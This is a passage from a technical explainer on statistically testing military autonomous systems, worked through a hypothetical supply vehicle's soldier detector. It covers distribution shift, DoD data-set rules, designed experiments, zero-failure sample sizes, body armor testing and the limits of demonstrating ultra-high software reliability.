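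The overall measure was also a poor guide to accuracy. Between 15 and 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, yet the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5 and 10 percent. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily, from 4 to 28 percent. Cody and colleagues present the correlation between this second share and the loss of accuracy as an answer to critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. But this share would also be high for a vehicle with an easy job, and the correlation comes from one set of digits and one kind of change. Sorting the images within each angle gives better evidence that missing combinations matter.

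### Distribution shift

The rotated digits are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The set difference can detect a shift that brings new combinations, as when the vehicle first encounters prone soldiers at night, but not a change in how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose the detector misses one person in 2,000 by day and one in 100 by night, and 90 percent of the test images show daylight. The average miss rate in the test is about 1 in 690. If the unit then does 80 percent of its driving at night, the rate rises to about 1 in 120. The set difference remains zero because training, testing and use all contain the same combinations.

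A shift can also change what a familiar condition looks like. A replacement camera with a different lens, or a new issue of ponchos in another fabric, changes the pixels the detector depends on but none of the labels in the tester's table.

An experimental US Air Force program for recognizing targets became much less accurate when its input data changed. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks about the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program performed well under perfect conditions, when all its data came from one sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a time from a slanted angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25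 percent of the time" with this data.

The often-repeated 90 percent was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy. Simpson considered this more worrying than the errors. An analyst who trusted that figure would expect ten wrong answers in a hundred and get about 75. Many trained models attach such a score to each answer, but the score comes from the same training as the answer, so it can be wrong under the same unfamiliar conditions.

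Simpson blamed the training data. His figures are rough, and he didn't say how many images were used. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which change caused the poor performance. Comparing the two data sets before the test would have shown that the overhead views were new, if someone had recorded viewing angle. Filling this gap in the data is harder. Defense One notes that the military may have plenty of overhead satellite or drone images but very few from other angles, and that pictures of foreign missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images generated from real ones, but these may not closely resemble real images.

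### The manual's rules on data

A developer can easily make a model look better than it is by testing it on images it has already seen. The Department of Defense therefore distinguishes four sets of data in Manual 5000.101:

| Data set | Purpose | Relation to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers use it; nobody may use it to judge operational performance |
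| Validation | Developers check learning and adjust the settings of the training process | Comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Both sides share it; it may come from the same population |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model copes with operational conditions | Testers keep it from the developers; it shares no instance with the other sets |

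The shared test set shows whether the detector has memorized its training images. Since it may come from the same population as those images, it can't show much about distribution shift. If the developers photographed soldiers only at one desert base, a detector can score well on thousands of unused images from that base and fail in a forest. The independent set has to represent operations, follow existing scenarios such as those for defense planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. It must include familiar conditions and new ones.

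Two sets with "no common instance" can still contain nearly identical images. A camera on the supply vehicle may take 30 images a second, so two neighboring images of the same soldier differ very little. If one goes into training and the other into the independent set, the detector is tested on almost the same image it was trained on. The team should divide the data by drive, and preferably also by place and by the soldiers who took part.

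A secret test set also becomes less secret as testers report results from it. Suppose the testers report that the detector fails on prone soldiers in ponchos, the developers add such images to their own data, and the testers run the same independent set again. The second score partly measures how well the developers responded to the first. Under the manual, testing may include making the independent set more comprehensive over time. New images reduce this problem if the testers keep some of them for later rounds.

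Two of the manual's suggested criteria for adequate testing closely match the measures above. Testers can assess how much the test data differ from the training data, and which interactions between features are present or absent compared with the operational environment. These criteria are examples, and the operational test agencies must define their own. Testers need the training data to make either comparison, so the department makes program managers responsible for getting access to it. After fielding, testers must also make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual shift in the data the system receives, in a timely way. For the supply vehicle, this could mean comparing each month's recordings with the training images and flagging combinations that appear for the first time.

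### Factors nobody listed

Every coverage figure depends on which factors are listed. Suppose a test of the ten-factor envelope includes all 180 pairs, for 100 percent coverage. A sergeant then asks whether the detector recognizes two soldiers carrying a stretcher, but everyone in the tests walked empty-handed. Adding "carrying a stretcher: yes or no" as an eleventh factor raises the number of pairs to 220. The same runs include 200 of them, so coverage drops to 91 percent.

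The choice of levels can hide a gap in the same way. If the tests define "night" as a clear night with a half moon, they omit most of the conditions soldiers mean by the word. Hazard analysis, accident reports and conversations with future users can suggest factors that the engineers missed. An enemy who studies the vehicle will look for other factors they missed.

Soldiers also take equipment to places its designers never considered. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle built for American roads with full pavement markings. A mission might take it to the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the left, or onto roads with no markings. The original test could have included every combination in the plan without a single run on the left side of the road. Before the unit drives the vehicle there, the testers would have to decide which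 old results still apply and which runs to repeat.

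## Designed experiments

Suppose an early prototype of the supply vehicle hits the dummy in 12 of 100 runs. The engineers need to know whether dust, posture or speed is responsible, because each would need a different repair. A covering array has too few runs to measure how much each condition matters. Even with 100 runs, the engineers may not be able to tell which condition is responsible if they changed several at once between runs.

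In tests of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a laser-guided rocket, testers made all the low-altitude runs at short range and all the high-altitude runs at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but analysts couldn't determine whether altitude or range was the main cause, according to DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013). Statisticians call two factors confounded when they change together. Some low-altitude runs at long range and some high-altitude runs at short range would have separated the effects of altitude and range.

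A designed experiment avoids this problem because testers choose runs that allow the comparisons they want to make. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) defines it as a test planned specifically to determine the effect of one or more factors on one or more measured responses.

### Varying all the factors at once

In a full factorial design, testers run every combination of the factor levels. The vehicle's five two-level factors give 32 combinations, and nine trials of each make 288. Half the trials take place in dust and half in clear air. Both halves contain the same mixture of light, posture, clothing and speed, so any difference in their stopping rates comes from dust or from chance. Testers can use the same 288 trials to compare prone dummies with standing ones, again with half the trials in each group, and to do the same for the other three factors.

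The number of trials a team needs depends on which errors it will tolerate. The significance level is the probability of reporting an effect where none exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size when it does exist. Suppose the team wants 80 percent power, at a 5 percent significance level, to detect a drop in the stopping rate from 95 to 85 percent. A standard approximation gives the number of trials at each level:

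> n ≈ [1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal quantiles for the chosen significance level and power. The 0.90 is the average of the two stopping rates. With 144 trials per level, the factorial design meets the requirement for all five factors.

A team that changed one factor at a time would need 140 trials under baseline conditions and another 140 for each of the five changes, or 840 in total. At ten minutes per trial, that is 140 hours of driving compared with 48. The longer test also couldn't detect interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, because no trial would combine two changes, such as a prone dummy in a poncho.

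The factorial design has limits. Suppose dust lowers the stopping rate by ten points more for prone soldiers than for standing ones. Detecting that difference means comparing four groups of 72 trials, and the team would need about four times as many trials to have the same power as for a ten-point effect of a single factor. Testing five factors at the 5 percent level also gives a roughly 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm when no factor has an effect. The 288 trials can help engineers find what to fix, but they are far too few to show that the vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 encounters.

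Testers can also run half of the combinations. If daylight, clear air, standing posture, field uniform and 10 km/h are the easy levels, they can keep only the combinations with an even number of easy levels. This leaves 16 combinations, including the one with no easy level, a prone soldier in a poncho on a dusty night at 30 km/h. Sixteen results are just enough to estimate 16 quantities: the overall average, the main effects of the five factors, and the ten interactions between pairs of factors. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) uses the term "resolution V" for designs like this one, which separate main effects and two-factor interactions from one another.

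The half-fraction, however, confounds each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one. If the vehicle has particular trouble with prone soldiers in ponchos in dust, testers can't distinguish this from an interaction between light and speed. They usually accept this risk because a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate in most systems.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the half-fraction saves set-ups more than trials. The team still needs about 140 trials per level, so it would run each of the 16 combinations 18 times, again for a total of 288 trials. But a half-fraction also lets the team add a factor without adding trials. Including a wet or dry road makes 64 possible combinations, and running half of them nine times each still takes 288 trials. The Navy's operational test manual had warned that extra conditions could make a test grow exponentially. In 2013, DOT&E criticized the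 Navy's test force and called this guidance inappropriate, because many designs can add factors without making the test much larger.

Measuring a more informative response can reduce the number of trials needed. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) points out that recording whether a shot hit or missed provides less information than recording the distance by which it missed. For the supply vehicle, testers could measure the distance left between bumper and dummy. If this margin follows a normal distribution with constant spread, the drop from 95 to 85 percent corresponds to a shift of 0.61 standard deviations, which the team can detect with about 43 trials per level instead of 140. This reduction is lost if the detector sometimes misses the dummy, because the vehicle then drives on and there is no margin to measure.

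Measuring the distance at which the detector first reports a person avoids part of this difficulty. American researchers used this measure in 2009 when they tested six algorithms for detecting moving pedestrians from a moving platform. In *A final evaluation of pedestrian detection and tracking from a moving platform*, Bodt and Camden (2010) describe the work as part of a series on operating uncrewed ground vehicles safely near people.

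### Running the trials on a range

Even a balanced set of trials can give misleading results if the team runs them in a convenient order. For example, if the team does all the clear-air runs in the morning and all the dusty ones in the afternoon, and the camera lens gets dirtier during the day, the analysis will attribute failures caused by the dirty lens to dust in the air. Randomizing the order of the runs prevents the state of the lens from systematically favoring one dust level. Similarly, if the more skilled crew always operates the new system and the less skilled crew the old one, the comparison partly measures the crews. The National Research Council recommends assigning users at random or, preferably, balancing the groups using their results on a preliminary test.

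Replication means repeating a combination to find out how much results vary when the listed conditions stay the same. The nine trials of each combination count as replicates only if the team sets up each one from scratch, because driving nine times at a dummy that nobody has moved mostly repeats one scene.

Blocking deals with a difference that the team can't avoid and doesn't want to study. Suppose the team has two prototypes, and one has slightly weaker brakes. It can run the half-fraction described above with one vehicle and the other 16 combinations with the second. Each vehicle is then tested equally often at every level of every factor, and at every pair of levels of any two factors, so the weaker brakes don't distort the estimates of each factor's effect or of the interactions between two factors.

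Some factors are hard to change between runs. A team can move a dummy in a minute, but it has to wait hours for darkness. It can instead hold nine daytime and nine nighttime sessions, and in each one run all 16 combinations of the other four factors in random order, for the same total of 288 runs. This is called a split-plot design, after farm trials in which researchers treated a whole field one way, for example with irrigation, and split it into plots for different seeds.

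Runs in the same session share the weather, the moon and the crew, so 16 runs on one night provide less information about night driving than 16 runs on 16 nights. If results within a session have a correlation of ρ, the 144 night runs are equivalent to only 144 ÷ (1 + 15ρ) independent runs for estimating the effect of light. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 58, well below the required 140. Analysts who ignore the sessions will overstate their certainty about the effect of light. Comparisons between dusty and clear runs within a session are less affected because both take place on the same night.

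### Fitting a model to the results

Comparing 144 trials with another 144 averages over all the other conditions. To estimate the risk in one combination, analysts fit a model to all the results. An ordinary straight-line model could predict a probability below zero or above one. Logistic regression avoids this by modeling the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle fails to stop, the model is:

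> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·light + b₂·dust + b₃·posture + b₄·clothing + b₅·speed + b₃₄·posture·clothing + the other nine pairs

Each factor is 0 at its easy level and 1 at its hard level. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. Suppose it gives b₀ = −4.6, b₃ = 1.1, b₄ = 0.7 and b₃₄ = 1.4. By day, in clear air and at 10 km/h, the other terms are zero and the model predicts these failure probabilities:

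| | Field uniform | Poncho |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1% | 2% |
| Prone | 3% | 20% |

The detector's odds of failure roughly triple when a soldier is lying down and double when the soldier wears a poncho. Without an interaction, the odds for a prone soldier in a poncho would be six times the baseline, which is a failure probability of about 6 percent. The interaction coefficient of 1.4 multiplies the odds by another factor of four and raises the probability to 20 percent. Engineers who saw only the two main effects might collect more images of prone soldiers and of ponchos separately, but the detector needs images of prone soldiers wearing ponchos.

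The full model has 16 coefficients. If a tenth of the 288 trials fail, analysts have only about 29 failures to estimate them from, and many of the estimates will be poor. If every failure involves a prone dummy, the ordinary fit does not converge because the posture coefficient grows without limit. Analysts can then penalize extreme coefficients or drop interactions that engineers have good reason to consider negligible.

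### Adoption in military testing

Designed experiments had been used in farming and industry for decades when the National Research Council reviewed American defense testing in 1998. Its panel examined test plans for systems including the Longbow Apache helicopter and a missile warning system. It found some good uses of randomization and fractional designs, but no evidence of a methodical approach to planning tests. The panel concluded that the Pentagon's practice fell short of the best in industry and that fairly modest effort could improve it substantially.

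DOT&E's *Design of Experiments (DOE) in Test and Evaluation* (2009) records that representatives of the operational test agencies met with DOT&E and two NIST experts in February 2009 and endorsed experimental design as a discipline. The 2010 guidance made it part of DOT&E's review of test plans. DOT&E would look for a goal tied to the mission, quantitative responses, the factors that affect them, a method for varying those factors across developmental and operational testing, and figures for statistical power and confidence.

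By 2013, DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, was complaining that the Navy's test force used the terms of experimental design without applying the method. For nearly all its designs, the force calculated the number of runs from a comparison of one overall average with one required value. That calculation would give the same answer for the rocket test with confounded factors as for a good design with the same number of runs. Gilmore allowed exceptions for equipment that only has to meet a threshold, such as body armor. The current rules are less demanding than his memorandum. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires test strategies to describe responses, factors, levels and sample sizes, but power and confidence only "where appropriate".

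An Army plan for a modified Stryker armored vehicle shows how such a design works with soldiers. On the new scout version, the crew stored its long-range sensor inside instead of mounting it on the roof, and the Army wanted to know whether scouts could still do their job. Dunn and Fowler (2012), in *Merging Operational Realism with DOE Methods in Operational Testing*, set out 16 missions with three factors:

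| Mission | Day, sensor deployed | Day, not deployed | Night, sensor deployed | Night, not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Route reconnaissance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The responses were experts' ratings and a survey of the unit. The plan also included smaller experiments on particular tasks within these missions, such as 16 timed trials of setting up an observation post. For those trials, Dunn and Fowler calculated 98 percent power at a 10 percent significance level. That figure is correct for a difference of two standard deviations between levels, a very large effect. For a difference of one standard deviation, the power is about 57 percent, so the test could easily miss a change that matters to a scout crew.

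### What changes with a trained model

Conventional designs need few runs because they assume that effects are simple. Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command, asked the National Research Council's panel how a handful of tests could reveal performance in a much larger number of scenarios. The panel answered with the example of a hypothetical missile, tested once at each of four distances, with and without obscurants such as smoke. If analysts assume nothing about how the eight scenarios relate, the estimate for each has the variance of a single shot, σ². If they assume that smoke adds the same error at every distance, the variance falls to 0.625σ². If they also assume that the error grows linearly with distance, it falls to 0.475σ² or 0.275σ², depending on the scenario. Even 0.475σ² is about the variance that twice as many shots would give without any assumptions.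 If the assumptions are wrong, however, the estimates are biased despite their low variance.

A trained detector can easily violate them. Suppose the supply vehicle's detector works well at noon and at night, but the camera is blinded when the sun is directly ahead and less than 8 degrees above the horizon. A test with the levels "day" and "night" has no runs near these conditions, so its results don't reveal the failure. The panel advised testing more where performance varies more, but testers first have to find out where that is.

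Space-filling designs spread the runs across the whole range of each factor instead of placing them at the ends. In a Latin hypercube, the best-known type, a team planning 20 runs divides each factor's range into 20 intervals and uses each interval once, in a different order for each factor. Twenty daytime runs with the sun between 0 and 60 degrees above the horizon would then include two or three below 8 degrees, while also trying 20 speeds and 20 levels of dust. Coverage becomes sparse quickly as factors are added. Dividing each of ten factors into a high and a low half gives 1,024 combinations, so 200 runs leave at least 824 untested. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests that testers running simulations with many dimensions partition the space, combine related variables or increase the sample.

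Space-filling runs seldom repeat a condition, which is a weakness when outcomes vary between apparently identical runs. In 2013, DOT&E listed these designs as a way to find problem cases, mainly in deterministic software, and advised against this kind of search in operational tests of systems whose results vary by chance. The supply vehicle is such a system, since no two drives produce the same images. A sensible compromise is to use space-filling runs during development to find weak regions, then replicated factorial runs to measure the failure rate there. According to the National Research Council, the less the results vary within a scenario, the fewer repetitions it requires and the more scenarios a team can test.

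A Gaussian-process model helps testers choose where to look next. It predicts the response at an untested condition from the tested ones, giving more weight to nearby conditions, and attaches an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. Suppose the testers initially expect a stopping margin of 5 meters with a standard deviation of 3. They assume that the correlation between two sun angles *d* degrees apart is exp(−d²/200). The vehicle then stops with 8 meters to spare when the sun is at 30 degrees. If measurement error is negligible, the model predicts:

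| Sun angle | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.0 m | 0 m | 0% |
| 20° | 6.8 m | 2.4 m | 0.2% |
| 10° | 5.4 m | 3.0 m | 3.4% |

The next run should therefore be at a low sun angle. But the model assumes that performance changes smoothly, which is false at a cliff. If the vehicle also stops with 8 meters to spare at 10 degrees, the model predicts a margin of almost 8 meters at 7 degrees, with a standard deviation below 1 meter, even though the vehicle would be blinded by the sun and hit the dummy. Testers can shorten the assumed range of correlation or model the two sides of a suspected cliff separately, but both require more runs. Testers also need to know what might cause a cliff, such as a camera that changes mode at dusk.

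In a sequential design, testers choose each group of runs based on earlier results. The Department of Defense recommends this for autonomous systems because the range of conditions they may face is so large. A team might screen ten factors with a small fractional design, keep the four that seem to matter, and use most of its runs to study those. Testers need to set rules for this process in advance. If they check for a significant effect five times as the data accumulate, each time at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. If they concentrate runs near failures, the share of failed runs no longer estimates how often the vehicle would fail in use.

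Developers may also replace the software halfway through the test. If the old version did all the day runs and the new version all the night runs, version and light are confounded. The 18 sessions described earlier offer some protection because each contains all 16 combinations of the other factors. If the team alternates day and night sessions, an update between sessions leaves both versions with a nearly balanced set of runs, and analysts can add "version" to the model as a factor. The comparison is most precise when both versions get the same inputs, for example when the team runs recorded camera images through each detector.

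The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new data. Suppose the old version of a detector failed in 6 of 144 runs and the new one in 1 of 48. If testers give the old runs half weight, they have the equivalent of 4 failures in 120 runs, or 3.3 percent. Testers must choose the weight by judgment, and half is high if developers have retrained the detector.

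### Can battle be divided into factors?

Soldiers and testers have long objected that a realistic operational test needs free play, in which units make their own decisions, enemies react, and the result may depend on a chain of events that no test plan contains. Dunn and Fowler acknowledge that the wish for free play has traditionally limited or ruled out scientific test methods.

They reply that only the unit under test needs to play freely, and the test team can control almost everything around it. In the Stryker plan, a group of testers acts as the unit's higher headquarters and sends it orders and intelligence, while the opposing force makes contact when the team tells it to. The scouts respond as they see fit. If their choices cause the test to miss a planned combination, the team adds missions at the end to cover it.

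Deliberately varying conditions works well when the team can control them, as with the time of day or the type of mission. Conditions left to chance may never be tested. In a draft test plan for a Navy assault ship, the testers meant only to record the angle from which threats arrived, even though they steered the targets by remote control and the ship's guns were not symmetrical. The test could have seemed realistic yet included no attacks from the weaker side. An unscripted exercise in which everything changes at once also provides only one observation, so if the supply vehicle fails, nobody can be sure why.

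The objection is stronger when applied to the enemy. Dunn and Fowler want the opposing force to see itself as a "challenging enabler, not competitor", and a force in that role has little reason to look for weaknesses outside the plan. A real enemy might discover that a scarecrow in a uniform stops every supply vehicle. A factorial experiment can measure how often this trick works and whether it depends on light or distance, but only after someone has thought of it. Testers should therefore set aside some missions in which the opposing force can try to win, and use the tricks that succeed as factors in the next experiment.

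## How many trials a safety claim needs

The supply vehicle's claim is that it has fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters under every combination of conditions. The simplest test that can support this claim is a long enough series of runs without failure.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the vehicle stops with probability *R* in each encounter and the encounters are independent. It then stops in all of *n* encounters with probability *Rⁿ*. A vehicle that falls short of the claim can still get through a test by luck, and the testers want this to happen at most 5 percent of the time. For a confidence level *C*, here 95 percent, they need:

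> Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

If the claim is that the vehicle stops at least 95 percent of the time, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs without a failure. Stricter claims need far more runs, and so does a plan that tolerates one failure:

| Claimed reliability | Highest failure rate | Runs with no failure | Runs with at most one failure |
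|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

At ten minutes per run, 2,995 runs take three weeks of driving day and night, and three million would take 57 years. The claim covers 32 combinations, each needing 2,995 runs, so the whole test would need 95,840 runs and take about 22 months. The team doesn't have to raise the confidence level to allow for 32 separate tests, because the vehicle must pass all of them. A vehicle that breaks the claim in even one combination passes the whole test at most 5 percent of the time.

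The last column comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. For a vehicle that stops 95 percent of the time, the sum first drops below 5 percent at 93 runs. The team has to choose its plan before the first run. Suppose it plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 93 runs in the hope of passing under the other plan. This gives the same vehicle two ways to pass and raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.5 percent.

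Zero-failure plans need the fewest runs, but many good vehicles fail them. A vehicle that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. Under the longer plan that allows one failure, its chance of rejection drops to 8 percent.

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure probability *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Forty successful stops give a limit of 7.5 percent (the exact figure is 7.2), more than 70 times the rate the claim allows. After 150 runs without a failure, the limit is 2 percent, so the vehicle may still hit one soldier in 50.

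### Body armor

American forces have used this kind of reasoning for the ceramic plates in soldiers' vests. Testers ruin every plate they shoot, so they have to judge the rest from a sample. DOT&E's *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010) required them to shoot at least 60 plates, twice each, with the same type of bullet before approving a design. They put six plates through each of nine conditions, including extreme heat, salt water and a soak in jet fuel, and dropped the remaining six before shooting them. They had to show with 90 percent confidence that plates stop the bullet at least 90 percent of the time on the first shot and at least 70 percent on the second. The protocol also limited the dent that a stopped bullet leaves in the clay behind the plate, which stands in for the soldier's body.

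A design could pass this test even if the first shot went through two of the 60 plates. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) reviewed the plan and calculated that a design that stops exactly 90 percent of bullets has a 5.3 percent chance of passing, while one that stops 98 percent has an 88 percent chance. A manufacturer therefore has to exceed the requirement by a wide margin to be reasonably sure of approval.

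The council acknowledged that a test which tolerates penetrations may look bad. A plan with 22 plates and no penetrations would support the same claim, since the zero-failure rule requires ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 21.9 plates. However, it would reject the 98 percent design 36 percent of the time, and testers could shoot only about two plates per condition. The Army's earlier plan seemed stricter because a single catastrophic penetration could fail a design, but it used only 15 plates to test resistance to penetration. Even if all 15 had faced the same bullet, which they did not, a test with no penetrations would have supported a stopping rate of only 86 percent.

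The plates probably do much better than the 90 percent claim, which sounds weak for equipment that has to save lives. The National Research Council reported no known deaths from issued plates failing against the bullets they were designed to stop, although some casualties came back without their armor, so examiners could not check it. A test of 60 plates could not have shown that level of performance on its own.

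This reasoning works well for plates because a manufacturer makes thousands of them to one design, so a random sample gives evidence about the rest. The contract specifies the bullet and its speed, and plates have no software updates that could change how they perform. DOT&E also proposed shooting 8 to 32 plates from later production lots, depending on lot size, to check that quality had not slipped.

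Sixty supply vehicles running the same software have the same detector, with the same blind spots. Testing each vehicle once is hardly better than testing one vehicle 60 times. The encounters vary, but testers can't draw a random sample of future encounters. Developers may also retrain the detector after the test, so the results may no longer apply.

### Where testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers want a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per mission. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* defends such requirements as reasonable. Even if a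 critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of one failure in 30 years.

Software gives either the right or the wrong output for any given input and internal state, but Butler and Finelli point out that the inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world. Failures therefore look random to an observer, so testers can apply probability to them and describe them by a rate.

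Measuring a very low failure rate directly takes a very long time. A failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour mission corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

The remaining premise is that engineers can't calculate the low failure rate from higher rates that are easier to measure. They can do this for hardware. If two separate power supplies each fail once in 1,000 missions for unrelated reasons, both will fail in about one mission in a million. Engineers have tried the same approach with software by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and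 Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and more than one version failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if the failures were independent.

Two detectors on the supply vehicle could have the same problem. Suppose each misses 1 soldier in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same soldier in 1 of 10,000 encounters. But suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 2 percent of scenes, where each detector misses half the soldiers. Even if the detectors err independently within those scenes, both miss the same soldier in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent of encounters, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate expected under full independence. The team could discover this only by testing the two detectors together, which brings back the original problem of test length.

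Butler and Finelli allow an exception to this conclusion for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system with the same very low failure rate receives one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can expect the first failure after about 16 months of testing. The supply vehicle also meets few soldiers per day, but each encounter on a range takes minutes. Testers could replay recorded images through the detector much faster, but this would test only the detector, not the brakes.

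Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that testing can demonstrate for all software. The limit depends on how much failure-free testing a project can carry out. Faster computers had raised the limit by making very long simulated tests possible, but they had also made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment recognizes a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid.

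Engineers disagree about what to do when a requirement lies beyond the limit. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults as self-deception. Others cite the 1993 argument to defend certifying software based on good development practice, without stating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, because good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable product and a decision-maker still needs to know how much doubt remains. Their view seems right for the supply vehicle, because a commander can weigh a limit of 1 collision in 200 encounters against the danger of sending a driver. A statement that the developers followed the recommended procedures is much less useful for that decision.

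### Replies to the argument

A Bayesian analysis can shorten the test by adding earlier evidence to it. The team starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses its beliefs about the failure rate before the test. A convenient choice is a prior that counts as much as *b* failure-free encounters. After *n* actual runs without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is:

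> 1 − e^(−(b + n) ÷ 1,000)

With *b* = 2,000, reaching 95 percent takes about 1,000 clean runs instead of almost 3,000. But the formula gives 86 percent when *n* is zero, so the team has to be 86 percent sure of the claim before the vehicle's first run. It needs evidence for this belief that would persuade someone who doesn't share it.

Littlewood and Strigini favor the Bayesian approach because it directly gives the probability that the system will keep working. They also show that a short test adds little evidence when the requirement is extreme. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of another million. An observer who gives even odds of a million hours after such a test must essentially have believed in those odds before it.

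Experience with similar systems is one possible source of such a belief. Suppose a company has built eight products with the same methods, and all eight met their reliability requirements. If nothing else is known about how often those methods succeed, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90 percent, that the next product will meet its requirement. That still leaves a 10 percent chance that it won't. The calculation also assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products to check this. A detector with a good record on tall trucks may perform worse on a low supply vehicle, where the camera views a prone soldier from a different angle.

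Reliability growth models use a program's history of failures and repairs. The time between failures usually gets longer as developers fix faults, and the models project this trend forward. Littlewood and Strigini report that such predictions are often accurate for modest reliability requirements, but that further gains require increasingly long running times. In their record of a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and 1,054 units after 130. Developers had to run the program almost 12 times as long in total to make it less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. Data from some large systems included many faults that each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

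Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one small program to the reliability that flight control requires. Developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues, that test inputs resemble real ones, and that repairs don't introduce new faults. The last assumption is especially doubtful for a trained detector. When developers retrain it to recognize prone soldiers, they adjust many of the internal numbers it also uses to recognize standing ones.

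The most practical response is to make a narrower claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs more protection than that, its designers have to add separate safety mechanisms. Supporting the 1-in-10,000 figure for the software would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible test.

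The supply vehicle's unit could limit it to daylight and 10 km/h, which would leave 8 of the 32 combinations and shorten the test from 22 months to five and a half. Porter and colleagues propose a similar approach for systems that are hard to certify, modeled on medical residency. The force would field the least risky capability first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. A narrower claim depends on soldiers respecting its limits. A platoon that runs out of ammunition at midnight has a strong reason to send the vehicle anyway, and the daylight test provides no evidence about that trip.

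### What the formula assumes

The zero-failure rule applies to one fixed system. If the vehicle hits the dummy on run 1,500 and developers repair the software, the earlier 1,499 stops tested a different system from the repaired one. Strictly, the count restarts at zero, although testers may be able to reuse some results if the change is small and well understood. Testers will be strongly tempted to keep the old runs because they took ten days of continuous driving.

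The rule also assumes that the trials resemble encounters in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, because its users do different things with it. The supply vehicle's claim sets a limit for each combination, so the unit's mixture of day and night driving doesn't matter, but details outside the list still do. If the dummy always lies in the middle of the track and real soldiers usually lie near the edge, 2,995 clean runs may not support the claim for those soldiers. A team that deliberately searches for difficult scenes tests them more often than they occur in real use, so it has to reweight its results before it can estimate a failure rate.

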